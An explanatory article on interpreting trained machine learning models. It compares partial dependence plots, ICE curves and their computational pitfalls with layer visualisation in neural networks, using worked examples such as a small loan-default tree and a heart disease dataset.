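# Partial dependence plots and the visualisation of neural network layers: two ways to interpret a trained model

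## Trained models, hidden layers and the two distinctions between interpretation methods

Partial dependence plots and layer visualisations are tools for studying a machine learning model after training. A partial dependence plot is a graph of how the model's average prediction changes as an analyst varies one or two of its inputs. A layer visualisation is a picture of what the inner layers of a neural network respond to. An analyst only has to run the model and collect its predictions to draw the plot, but needs access to the network's inner layers to produce the visualisation. Both tools belong to interpretable machine learning, a field that exists because many accurate models are too large for anyone to understand by reading them.

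### A model as a function

Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, use "model" only for the function that turns features (the input values that describe one case) into a prediction. In symbols, ŷ = f̂(x), where x is the list of feature values, ŷ is the prediction, and the hats mark estimates obtained from data. They call the algorithm that finds this function the learner. Below, "interpretation" means interpreting the function.

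Wright and colleagues' running example is a table of 270 patients with 13 features each, such as age, type of chest pain and the result of a thallium stress test. About 44% of the patients have heart disease, and the model has to predict whether a given patient does. Wright and colleagues first fit a decision tree, which divides the patients step by step, so a doctor can trace any patient's path through it. The first split is on the thallium test. Among patients with a normal result, 22% have heart disease, compared with 74% of the rest. For patients whose result is not normal, the next split is on the number of major blood vessels that show up under fluoroscopy, an X-ray technique. If at least one shows up, the tree predicts heart disease.

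They also train a neural network on the same table. Its inputs must be numbers, so each category of a feature such as chest pain becomes its own column, which increases the number of features from 13 to 22. The output is a probability of heart disease between 0 and 1. The network classified every patient in the test data correctly, though a test set drawn from 270 patients is small. But it has nothing like the tree's branches, so a doctor could not tell by looking at it how age affected its predictions.

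An image classifier is the same kind of function with far more inputs. *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, uses a model that tells cats from dogs. The model takes a photograph of 180 by 180 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 97,200 numbers. It outputs a single number, which the user interprets as "cat" or "dog".

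A patient's age means something on its own, but the blue value of one pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours, and this difference matters when choosing a method. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) criticises methods that score individual pixels because a pixel's meaning depends on other pixels and is far removed from a concept such as "dog". A plot of the average prediction against one pixel's value would be valid but almost useless.

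### What a neural network adds

A neural network is a chain of simpler functions called layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The layers between the input and the output layer are called hidden layers. The heart disease network has two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 neurons, followed by an output layer with one neuron.

A neuron does a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. The most common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a whole layer the formula is

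x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = σ(W x⁽ᵏ⁾ + b),

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the layer's input, W holds the weights, b holds the biases and σ is the activation function. The number a neuron outputs for a given input is its activation. Take a neuron with two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.2. For the inputs 2 and 0.4 the sum is 1 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the activation is 0.8. If the second input rises to 1.5, the sum falls to −0.3 and the activation is zero.

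This is easy to follow for one neuron, but harder for a whole network because it has so many weights and biases. With one weight per connection and one bias per neuron, the heart disease network has 3,585 adjustable numbers, and the cat and dog classifier has 1,569,089.

In a convolutional layer of an image network, a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image and performs the same calculation at every position. The results form a map, called a channel, of where the filter responded. The first convolutional layer of the cat and dog classifier has 32 channels, each with 178 by 178 neurons (31,684 in total) that share the same weights. Each filter covers three by three pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights and a bias. The 32 filters together account for the 896 parameters that the textbook lists for the layer.

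Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues picture a layer's output as a cube. Two of its dimensions give the position in the image and the third gives the channel. Each cell is one neuron's activation, and a slice at a fixed channel is an activation map, which an analyst can display as a picture. The textbook does this for a photograph of a cat, and the sixth channel of the first layer picks up diagonal edges. Readers who train the network themselves may find something else in that channel, because training does not put the same filters in the same places every time. A claim about the sixth channel of one trained network therefore does not apply to another.

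According to *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, channels in the first layers of an image network usually respond to edges and simple textures, those in later layers to more complex patterns, and those in the last convolutional layers to objects or parts of objects. A unit is a single neuron or channel, although Molnar also uses the word for entire layers and the final class outputs.

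A gradient describes how fast a number changes when each of the quantities it depends on changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to the weights to adjust them in the direction that reduces the error. Interpretation usually uses the gradient of an output or an activation with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. For the neuron above, at the inputs 2 and 0.4, this gradient is (0.5, −1). A small increase in the first input raises the activation by half as much, and a small increase in the second lowers it by as much as the input increased. At the inputs 2 and 1.5, the gradient is zero because the sum is negative and small changes in the inputs don't affect the activation.

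*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) points out that neural networks generally have a gradient with respect to their inputs. An analyst can use this gradient to alter an image little by little until a chosen unit responds strongly. This does not work with a decision tree, because its prediction is constant within each group of patients and jumps at the boundary, so the gradient is zero or does not exist.

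### Interpretable by design or post hoc

One way to get a model that people can understand is to restrict the learning algorithm so that it can only return readable models, such as a linear regression or a short decision tree. Molnar, in *Methods Overview*, calls this interpretability by design. The other way is post hoc interpretation, which analyses a finished model without changing it. Partial dependence plots and layer visualisations are both post hoc methods.

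Models designed to be readable also have limits. Molnar would call only the simplest models "entirely interpretable", if any. Nobody can grasp a linear regression with hundreds of features as a whole, even though each coefficient has a clear meaning. Researchers are still developing readable models. The method in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) uses the internal representations of an existing model to work out which data are relevant to a case, but it computes the prediction with a separate linear formula that a user can inspect.

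The distinction between readability by design and post hoc interpretation is also not sharp. Logistic regression usually counts as readable by design, yet analysts routinely convert its coefficients into odds ratios after training, which is a post hoc step. Post hoc methods also work on models that are already readable. For example, the partial dependence plot of an ordinary linear regression is always a straight line, so it is a useful test of the plotting code.

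Post hoc interpretation calculates the explanation separately from the prediction, so the explanation can be wrong about the model. The size of this risk depends on the method. Molnar considers curves drawn directly from the model's predictions faithful to it. He is warier of LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that divide a prediction into contributions from each feature, because they add a further estimation step.

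### What a method reads and what its statement covers

Analysts sort post hoc methods by two questions. What does the method need to read? And which inputs does its statement cover?

A model-agnostic method uses only a model's inputs and predictions, so it works on any kind of model. For example, someone could fill in an online car insurance form twice, changing only the driver's age, and compare the two quotes. This works whether the quotes come from a formula, a neural network or a clerk with a price list. According to Molnar, model-agnostic methods take a sample of data, change something in it, collect the model's predictions and aggregate them.

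A model-specific method uses the internal parts of one kind of model. If the insurer publishes its formula, a customer can look up the surcharge per thousand kilometres driven, but only because the model is a formula that contains that number. In neural networks the internal parts are gradients, activations and weights, which *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) names in its definition. The section *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* in an earlier edition of Molnar's book is stricter, counting any method whose output consists of model internals as model-specific by definition.

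Whether a method is model-specific or model-agnostic depends on what it uses from the model, not on how many models it works with. Grad-CAM, for example, produces heatmaps of the image regions that mattered for a classification. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, call it "architecture-agnostic" because it needs no changes to a standard convolutional network. But they place it in a family of methods that are typically model-specific, because it uses gradients. An analyst who has only a vendor's prediction service cannot get those gradients and so cannot use Grad-CAM.

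A local method describes the model's prediction for a single input. "Your premium would be lower if you kept the car in a garage" is a local statement because it concerns one customer and may be false for the next. A global method describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset or input space, as in "premiums fall, on average, as drivers get older".

Those two versions of "global" differ slightly. *Dimensions of Interpretability*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, describes global methods as explaining the model over the entire input space by considering all available observations. In practice, the explanation depends on which observations are available. An average over the 270 heart patients describes the model's behaviour on patients like them, and a hospital with older patients could get a different average from the same model. As a middle ground, Molnar applies global methods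 to subsets of the data and calls the result regional.

The two distinctions are independent of each other and of the distinction between interpretability by design and post hoc interpretation. Innani and colleagues treat all three as separate axes, but people do conflate them. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026), for example, attributes the popularity of post hoc methods to "their model-agnostic nature", which many of them have but layer visualisation lacks. All four combinations of the two distinctions occur. The two insurance quotes are model-agnostic and local, while a heatmap of the pixels that influenced one classification is model-specific and local. Gini importance, which ranks features by how much they contributed to the splits in a forest of decision trees, is model-specific and global. The partial dependence plot is model-agnostic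 and global.

### The two methods and their usual places

Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence plots in *Greedy function approximation* (2001) to interpret models built from many small decision trees. The method sets an input to the same value in every row of the data, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. In *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, Molnar applies it to a model that predicts how many bicycles people will rent on a given day. To get the value for summer, he changes the season of every day in the data to "summer", leaves everything else as it was, and averages the predictions. For temperature, the plot is a curve that shows predicted rentals rising up to about 20 degrees Celsius, levelling off, and dropping slightly around 30.

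Partial dependence plots can be computed without looking inside the model. Friedman noted that the method could be used on any "black box", and he listed neural networks first among his examples. An example in the software library scikit-learn draws the plots for a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees, both trained on bike-sharing data. The method is therefore model-agnostic, and it is also global because it averages over all the rows. There is little disagreement about either label.

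Layer visualisation is a looser term for any picture of what a layer or its units compute. The picture may show the filters, the activation maps for one photograph, or the inputs that make a unit respond strongly, whether real images or ones constructed by optimisation. All of these require access to the network's layers, so layer visualisation is model-specific. A tutorial on the website TOPBOTS uses the same two methods to explain the distinction, since layer visualisation applies only to neural networks, whereas partial dependence plots suit many types of model.

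Layer visualisation is harder to classify as local or global. An activation map of one cat photograph looks local because it concerns a single input. An image constructed to excite a channel concerns no particular photograph, but it does not describe the model's predictions over a dataset either. Innani and colleagues say that deconvolution, an early technique of this sort, shows what a filter has learned to detect but not why the network made a specific prediction. The TOPBOTS tutorial uses "local" in a different sense. It applies the word to the study of individual filters because a filter is a small part of the network, regardless of how many inputs a statement covers.

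## Computing a partial dependence plot

The code for a partial dependence plot takes a few lines, since the method sets one input to the same value in every row and averages the predictions. But the analyst must choose which values to try, which rows to average over and how to take the average, or accept the software's defaults, and each of these choices can change the curve.

### The definition

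Let x_S stand for the chosen input or inputs and x_C for all the others, so that the model's prediction is f̂(x_S, x_C). Friedman, in *Greedy Function Approximation*, defines partial dependence as the expected prediction when x_S stays fixed and the other inputs vary:

PD(x_S) = E[f̂(x_S, X_C)] = ∫ f̂(x_S, x_C) p(x_C) dx_C

Here p(x_C) is the marginal density of the other inputs, which is their distribution across the whole population, regardless of x_S. Suppose a bank's model uses income and debt to predict whether a customer will default on a loan. The partial dependence at an income of 20,000 averages the model's predictions over the debts of all customers, including those who earn 80,000.

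Friedman considered a conditional average, taken only over customers who really earn 20, but preferred the marginal average over all customers because the conditional one also picks up associations between the inputs. For example, a model might ignore income and predict risk from debt alone. If low earners tend to have more debt, the conditional average falls as income rises, and a plot of it would make income look important to the model. The partial dependence is flat, which is correct because the model ignores income. However, the marginal average can include customers with combinations of inputs that rarely occur, which is a problem when inputs are strongly correlated.

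For some models, the partial dependence describes the effect of x_S completely. If the prediction is a sum, f̂ = g(x_S) + h(x_C), then PD(x_S) = g(x_S) + E[h(X_C)], which is g plus a constant. If the prediction is the product of g and h, the partial dependence is g multiplied by a constant. In other models, the shape of the effect depends on x_C, and the partial dependence averages over the different shapes. Friedman thought the average could still be a useful summary if the shape did not depend too strongly on x_C.

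Nobody knows p(x_C) exactly, so analysts replace the integral with an average over n rows of data:

P̂D(x_S) = (1/n) Σᵢ f̂(x_S, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾)

where x_C⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the other inputs of row i. The formula needs only the model's predictions, which is what makes the method model-agnostic. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, point out that the estimate involves two approximations. The average stands in for the integral, and the fitted model stands in for the true relationship between inputs and outcome. Someone who only wants to understand the model can ignore the second.

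### The procedure, on six rows

Greenwell, in *pdp*, an article about a package of that name for the programming language R, breaks the calculation for a single input into simple steps:

1. Choose a grid of values for the input.
2. Copy the data and overwrite the input's column with the first grid value in every row.
3. Run the model on the altered copy and average its predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other grid value.
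5. Plot the averages against the grid values.

Suppose the bank's model is a small decision tree. If income is 30 or more, it predicts a default risk of 0.1. If income is below 30, it predicts 0.2 for customers with debt below 10 and 0.6 for the rest. The bank has data on six customers. The table gives the tree's prediction for each customer, first with their real income and then with the income overwritten.

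| Customer | Income | Debt | Real income | Income set to 20 | Income set to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 28 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 60 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 70 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 80 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average | | | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

At an income of 20, two customers get 0.6 and four get 0.2, so the partial dependence is (2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.33. At an income of 60, it is 0.1. The tree has only one income threshold, so the curve is a step, with a value of 0.33 for incomes below 30 and 0.1 from 30 upwards.

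Molnar, in *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, calls the relationship between income and predicted default causal for the model, because the analyst changed the input and recorded how the prediction changed. Whether it also holds in the real world depends on factors outside the calculation, so the plot does not show that a pay rise would make a customer less likely to default.

### ICE curves

Each row in the last two columns of the table shows how the prediction for one customer changes with income, which the column averages don't show. Goldstein and colleagues called the curve for a single row an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. For row i, it is the function f̂(x_S, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾), with the row's other inputs held at their real values.

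The bank's data give six ICE curves. Those of customers 1 and 2 start at 0.6 and the other four start at 0.2, and all six drop to 0.1 at an income of 30. Because the tree uses only income and debt, customers with equal debt have identical curves, so a plot would show just two lines. The partial dependence at each income is the average of the six curves. Below 30 it is 0.33, a risk that the tree does not predict for anyone.

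Goldstein and colleagues also recommend marking each curve with a dot at the row's real value. The upper line would have dots at incomes of 20 and 25 and none beyond 30. The right-hand part of that line therefore describes customers with high debt and high income. The bank has no such customers, so the predictions there come from the tree's rule alone.

ICE curves consist of the same predictions that the steps above average. They require no extra predictions, so there is little reason not to keep them.

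### The grid and the cost

With k grid values and n rows, the procedure needs k × n predictions. Greenwell's example uses house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, where one input, the average number of rooms, takes 446 different values. Using all of them as the grid requires 225,676 predictions. A grid of 30 equally spaced values requires 15,180, and Greenwell considers the result very reasonable.

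Software packages provide a default grid if the analyst does not specify one. The scikit-learn reference page *partial_dependence* gives the default as 100 equally spaced values between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the input. This leaves out the lowest and highest twentieth of the data, so an analyst interested in the richest or poorest customers has to widen the range. According to Alibi's *Partial Dependence*, that Python library uses equally spaced points if the input has more distinct values than the grid has points, and otherwise uses the distinct values themselves.

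A coarse grid can distort the curve. Five equally spaced incomes from 20 to 80 would be 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. Plotting software joins the points with straight lines, so the curve would slope gently down from 0.33 at 20 to 0.1 at 35, although the tree's prediction jumps at 30. Equal spacing also puts points where there are few rows. Placing the grid points at quantiles instead leaves about the same number of rows between neighbouring values.

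The other way to save time is to average over fewer rows, as Friedman suggested for large datasets. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to check whether the sample is large enough. The analyst computes the curve with, say, 100 rows and again with 200, and sees whether the two closely match.

Some packages skip the averaging. By default, the R package plotmo varies one input and holds the others at a typical value, which is the median for numeric inputs. This takes one prediction per grid value, and Greenwell quotes its developer as calling the result "a poor man's partial dependence plot". The curve has the right shape if the model contains no interactions, meaning that the effect of one input never depends on another. The bank's tree contains an interaction. The median debt is 5, so this method would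 give a risk of 0.2 at an income of 20 instead of 0.33, and the two customers with high debt would not affect the plot.

### Categories, classes and pairs of inputs

For a categorical input, the categories themselves are the grid. The result is one number per category. A bar chart shows these numbers better than a line, because categories such as seasons or occupations have no distances between them. In Molnar's model of bicycle rentals, the bars for the four seasons are similar in height, except that winter's is lower and spring's is slightly lower.

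The heart disease network's input has a separate column of zeros and ones for each type of chest pain. If an analyst overwrites only one of these columns, some patients end up with two types of chest pain and others with none. The analyst can avoid this by overwriting the original chest pain column and letting the software encode the altered table again.

For a model that sorts cases into several classes, the analyst draws one curve per class. Older software often averages a quantity similar to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of the probability p, which changes the result. At an income of 20, the bank's tree gives an average probability of 0.33. Converting the six predictions to log-odds, averaging them and converting back gives 0.31. The difference is small here but grows when predictions lie close to 0 or 1, so the analyst should label the vertical axis with the scale used.

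With two chosen inputs, the grid consists of pairs of values and the result is a surface, usually drawn as a heatmap or with contour lines. The number of predictions rises quickly. A grid of 100 by 100 has 10,000 points, which requires about five million predictions on the 506 Boston rows. In the bank's case, the two-input plot would reproduce the tree as three flat areas at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, because no other input is left to average over.

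A surface can show how the effect of one input depends on another. In *Greedy Function Approximation*, Friedman trained boosted trees on 13,317 garnets to predict how much titanium each contained. The two most influential inputs were the amounts of gallium and zirconium. When either was at its lowest, the prediction hardly depended on the other. As one rose, the effect of the other grew. The curve for gallium alone cannot show this because it averages over all levels of zirconium.

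Partial dependence can be computed for more than two inputs, but the result is difficult to plot. Greenwell plots predicted ozone levels in Los Angeles against wind speed, temperature and air pressure by dividing the pressure readings into four overlapping ranges and drawing a separate panel for each.

### Marking where the data lie

The procedure produces a value at any grid point, whether or not the dataset has rows nearby. Friedman therefore drew small marks, called a rug, along the horizontal axis at the deciles, the nine values that divide the rows into ten equal groups. Where the marks are far apart, few rows support that part of the curve.

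In Molnar's bicycle model, predicted rentals fall as the wind gets stronger, but stay level between 25 and 35 kilometres per hour. The data contain very few days with wind that strong, and Molnar suspects that the model could not learn anything meaningful about them. Without marks to show how sparse the data are, a reader might conclude that cyclists stop caring once the wind is strong enough.

In the bank's data the marks would be at 20, 25, 28, 60, 70 and 80. The curve's only feature, the drop at 30, lies in the gap between 28 and 60. A tree with its threshold at 50 would make the same six predictions, so the data do not determine where the risk falls.

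On a two-input plot, the equivalent is to outline the region that contains the data. Greenwell's package can restrict the plot to the convex hull, the area inside a string pulled tight around all the points. This removes the emptiest corners, but the hull can still contain empty areas. For the bank's customers, it includes an income of 45 with a debt of 10, although nobody in the data is close to that combination. Plotting the rows as dots on the surface avoids the problem.

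### A shortcut for trees, and why it gives another answer

For decision trees, Friedman also described a faster calculation that does not go back to the data. It starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1. At a split on the chosen input, it follows only the branch that fits the grid value, and the weight stays the same. At a split on any other input, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight on each by the share of the split's training rows that went that way. The partial dependence is the weighted average of the predictions at the ends of the branches. For a model made of many boosted trees, the software combines the results from each tree.

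The first split in the bank's tree is on income, so at an income of 20 the calculation follows the branch for incomes below 30, with a weight of 1. The next split is on debt. Three of the six customers reached it during training, one with debt below 10 and two with more, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The result is 1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.47, compared with 0.33 from the row-by-row average.

Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they use different customers' debts. The definition uses the debts of all six customers, a third of whom have high debt. The shortcut uses only the debts of the customers who reached the split, those earning less than 30, and two thirds of them have high debt. The methods agree at an income of 60 because the tree does not use debt there.

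The shortcut's answer also depends on how the tree is arranged. The same predictions can come from a tree that splits on debt first and on income afterwards. All six customers pass through the debt split in that tree, so the weights are 4/6 and 2/6 and the result is 0.33. The two trees agree on every possible customer, yet the shortcut gives 0.47 for one and 0.33 for the other. (A learning algorithm would not build the second tree from these six rows, since one of its branches would be empty, but larger datasets raise the same problem.)

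Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for path-dependent TreeSHAP, a popular method for calculating SHAP values for trees that uses the same approximation. Trees with identical predictions can receive different explanations, and when inputs are correlated, the error may persist no matter how many rows the dataset has. If income and debt were independent, customers with incomes below 30 would have the same mix of debts as everyone else, and the gap would shrink as the dataset grew.

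Liu and colleagues tested how much Friedman's shortcut affects results in practice. They trained boosted trees on 96 public datasets, used partial dependence to split each model's predictions into the effects of single inputs and of combinations of inputs, and measured the importance of each effect. In 33 of the datasets, the shortcut changed the importance of a leading effect by more than 30% compared with the exact calculation over all rows. Averaging over a sample of just 100 rows caused errors of that size in only 9 datasets.

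The FastPD algorithm is both exact and fast. At each end point of a tree, it stores which rows would arrive there if the splits on the chosen inputs were ignored. It can then look up the correct share of rows for any grid value without running the model again. In a test with 20 trees and 8,000 rows, FastPD calculated the partial dependence for every combination of seven inputs in 1.3 seconds, while the plain row-by-row method took almost four hours. But it works only on tree models and needs more memory for deep trees.

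The popular library scikit-learn offers both calculations. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a chapter of its user guide, calls the row-by-row average "brute" and the shortcut "recursion". The shortcut is the default for the tree models that support it, including single regression trees, random forests for regression, and gradient boosting. All other models, including neural networks, use "brute". An analyst who fits the bank's tree as a regression tree and keeps the default settings gets 0.47.

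The user guide correctly warns that the two methods will probably disagree when inputs are correlated, because they treat unlikely combinations of inputs differently. Only "brute" estimates the quantity in Friedman's definition, so the choice between them is not just a matter of taste. Some analysts may prefer 0.47 because it reflects the debts that low earners really have, but they want a conditional average and should calculate one directly, so that the answer does not depend on the order of the splits.

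With "recursion", scikit-learn also reports a classifier's raw score instead of its probability. For one family of boosted models, it leaves out the starting prediction, which usually shifts the whole curve by a constant. ICE curves and weighted averages of the rows are available only with "brute". For most purposes, it is best to set the method to "brute" and, if that takes too long, to use a smaller grid or fewer rows.

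### Training data or held-out data

Analysts usually keep some rows back from training to test the model, so they have to choose whether to compute the plot from the training rows or the held-out rows. Some use the training data because it has more rows. Others worry that a model that has memorised its training data will give a misleading curve there. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) identifies where the errors come from and measures them.

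They compare the computed curve with the true one, which is the partial dependence of the real relationship f between inputs and outcome. The expected squared error at any grid value splits into parts:

E[(PD_f − P̂D_f̂)²] = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

Model bias is the error that a learning algorithm makes consistently across training samples. For partial dependence, it equals the model's own bias, averaged over the other inputs. Estimation bias is a consistent gap between the computed curve and the model's exact partial dependence. It is zero if the rows are new to the model, but may not be zero for training rows. Model variance is how much the curve would change if the algorithm trained on a different sample, and estimation variance is how much it would change if the analyst averaged over different rows.

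The estimation variance is the variance of the ICE curves at the grid value, divided by the number of rows n. At an income of 20, each of the bank's ICE curves is at either 0.6 or 0.2, and with six rows the standard error of the partial dependence is about 0.08. Six hundred rows with the same mix of debts would reduce it to about 0.008. At an income of 60, all the curves meet at 0.1, so the estimation variance is zero.

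Interactions between inputs make extra rows necessary. If the chosen input does not interact with the others, all ICE curves are parallel, and any single row gives the correct shape. Heiß and colleagues show that the estimation variance is then zero once each curve has been centred by subtracting its average height.

How much the other terms matter depends on the purpose. Liu and colleagues distinguish between explaining a particular model and using it to learn about the real relationship. A bank that wants to know what its current model does can ignore model bias and model variance, because its model is already fixed, and only needs enough rows. A researcher who wants to know how income relates to default has to consider all the terms.

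#### What the simulations found

Since the true curve is unknown for real data, Heiß and colleagues generated data from three known formulas. One had two strongly correlated inputs (a correlation of 0.9). Another was Friedman1, a standard test function:

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

The last was a physics formula for the interference of waves. Each also had two inputs with no effect on the outcome. The samples contained 1,250 or 10,000 rows. On each sample, the researchers trained two kinds of model: generalised additive models, which add up smooth curves for single inputs and pairs of inputs, and XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees. They tuned one version of each model well and deliberately made another overfit, meaning that it fitted the noise in its training data.

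They then computed the curves in three ways. The simplest was to train on all the rows and average over them. Another was to train on 80% of the rows and average over the remaining 20%. For cross-validation, they divided the data into five parts, trained on four and computed the curve on the fifth, did this for each part in turn, and averaged the five curves. They repeated everything 30 times with fresh data, using the same 100 grid values each time.

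Reusing the training data to compute partial dependence added negligible bias, even in the models that overfit. With 10,000 rows, for example, the tuned XGBoost model had a bias of 0.41 for the first input of the correlated setting when the curve came from training data, and 0.42 when it came from held-out data or cross-validation.

Those large biases come from the model. In the held-out case, the total squared error was 0.180, and variance accounted for only 0.004 of it. The tuned additive model had a bias of about 0.02 on the same task. XGBoost's bias is probably larger because the correlation leaves it without training rows for many of the combinations that enter the average. Changing the rows used for the plot does little to reduce this kind of error.

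The variance did depend on the choice of rows. The table shows the results, averaged over the grid, for XGBoost and input x₁ of Friedman1 with 1,250 rows.

| Rows used for the curve | Overfitting model, total variance | Overfitting model, estimation variance | Tuned model, total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,250 training rows | 0.086 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| 250 validation rows | 0.112 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
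| Cross-validation | 0.046 | 0.003 | 0.019 |

The validation set had a fifth as many rows, and its estimation variance was five times as high, as the 1/n rule predicts. But most of the variance came from the model. Cross-validation nearly halved the total variance for the overfitting model because it averages over five models, which cancels out some of the variation between them. It made little difference for the tuned model.

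All of these errors are small compared with the effect, so any of the three approaches would have shown the right shape. The true curve for x₁ rises from 0 to about 7.2 before turning down slightly, while a variance of 0.112 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.33.

Heiß and colleagues conclude that training data are safe and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good alternative if the model may be overfitting. Training data did better in their comparison partly because the validation set was so small. An analyst with a large separate test set loses nothing by using it. Cross-validation is less suited to explaining one particular model, because its curve describes the average of five other models trained on parts of the data.

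The simulations covered only two types of model and a handful of inputs, so they are weaker evidence about neural networks or data with hundreds of columns. In such cases an analyst can compute one curve on training rows and another on held-out rows, then compare the two. For tree models in scikit-learn, this comparison works only with the "brute" method. With "recursion", the analyst's rows determine only the grid, and the average always comes from the training data.

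## Checking a partial dependence plot for interactions and correlated inputs

A partial dependence plot can mislead even with plenty of rows and a fine grid. If an input affects different rows differently, the average can hide effects that are large or run in opposite directions. If an input is correlated with other inputs, the average includes combinations of values that never occur in the data.

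A small made-up model has both problems. Suppose it computes

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂

and both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, so a row with x₁ = 2 typically has x₂ near 1.8. If x₁ rises from 0 to 2, the partial dependence rises by 2. Two other ways of averaging the same model give 3.8 and 7.22, and none of the three contains a mistake.

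### When the curve is a complete description

The partial dependence on x₁ describes its effect completely if the model is additive, as f would be without its last term. With that term, the partial dependence is

PD(x₁) = x₁ + E[x₂²]/2 + x₁E[x₂] = x₁ + 0.5

because x₂ averages 0 and x₂² averages 1. The interaction term drops out, so the plot is the same straight line whether or not the model contains it. As Goldstein and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from a partial dependence plot alone that a model is additive.

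*Greedy Function Approximation* describes another favourable case, in which the model is a product of two effects and the partial dependence plot recovers each effect up to a constant factor. That factor can be zero, in which case the plot doesn't show the effect at all. For the model x₁x₂, the partial dependence on x₁ is x₁ times the average of x₂, so if x₂ averages 0, the curve is 0 everywhere.

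Friedman also suggested computing one partial dependence for x₁ and another for all the remaining inputs together, then measuring how well the two jointly predict the model's output on the training rows. If the inputs of f were independent, the best weighted sum of the two curves would explain only 60% of the variance in the predictions, which would indicate an interaction. At a correlation of 0.9, it explains 96%, because the two inputs are so similar that x₁x₂ is close to 0.9x₂², and the curve for x₂ can approximate the interaction term. A high figure therefore means that a sum would predict almost as well as the model on rows like these, but the model may still contain a strong interaction.

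### Effects that cancel out

The ICE curves of f, one for each row, are straight lines with slope 1 + x₂.

| x₂ in the row | Prediction at x₁ = 0 | Prediction at x₁ = 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

About 16% of rows have an x₂ below −1, and their curves fall while the average rises by 2. Without the model's first term, every slope would be lower by 1. Half the curves would then rise, half would fall, and the partial dependence would be flat, although x₁ would still change the prediction for nearly every row. A flat curve means that the input's effects average out to zero, so the input may still be important.

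Goldstein and colleagues produced this result with a real learning algorithm. They simulated 1,000 rows in which the outcome falls by 5 for each unit increase in one input when a second input is negative, and rises by 5 otherwise. Boosted trees learned the pattern, and the ICE curves formed a cross, but the partial dependence plot was nearly flat.

Goldstein and colleagues found the same thing when they reanalysed a depression trial with 156 patients who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. They predicted each patient's symptom score after 15 weeks with BART, a model that adds up many small decision trees. The partial dependence on treatment was flat, suggesting that the choice of treatment makes no difference. For individual patients, however, switching treatment changed the predicted score by up to 3 points in either direction, a range that covers almost 20% of the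 spread in observed scores. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones, a difference that the flat curve does not show.

### Finding the input responsible

Checking for interactions takes the least computation with ICE curves, but the curves often start at different heights, which makes differences in slope hard to see. For f, each curve's height at x₁ = 0 is x₂²/2. Centred ICE curves remove these differences by subtracting each curve's value at one chosen point, usually the lowest or highest value of the input. The curves of f then fan out from a single point. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slope of each curve. These slope plots all coincide if there is no interaction, but for f they are horizontal lines at different heights, given by 1 + x₂.

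Neither plot shows which other input causes the differences, but an analyst can look for it by colouring the curves by a likely candidate. In the Boston housing data, the partial dependence of predicted house prices on the age of the houses is largely flat. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the centred curves by the average number of rooms, and found that predicted prices mostly rose with age in areas with larger houses and fell with age in the others. This works well if the analyst guesses the right input, but that can take many tries when there are dozens of inputs.

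A two-input partial dependence plot tests a suspected interaction more directly. For both f and the bank's tree, it reproduces the whole model. In a model with more inputs, it can still hide interactions with the other inputs. The number of pairs to plot also grows quickly, reaching 55 with eleven inputs.

Regional plots divide the data into groups within which the effect is similar, and draw a separate curve for each. Sometimes the groups are obvious, such as species. In *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, Molnar models the probability that a penguin is female. Across all penguins, the probability falls as body mass increases. The curves for each species show the same pattern for Adelie and Gentoo penguins, but body mass makes little difference for Chinstraps.

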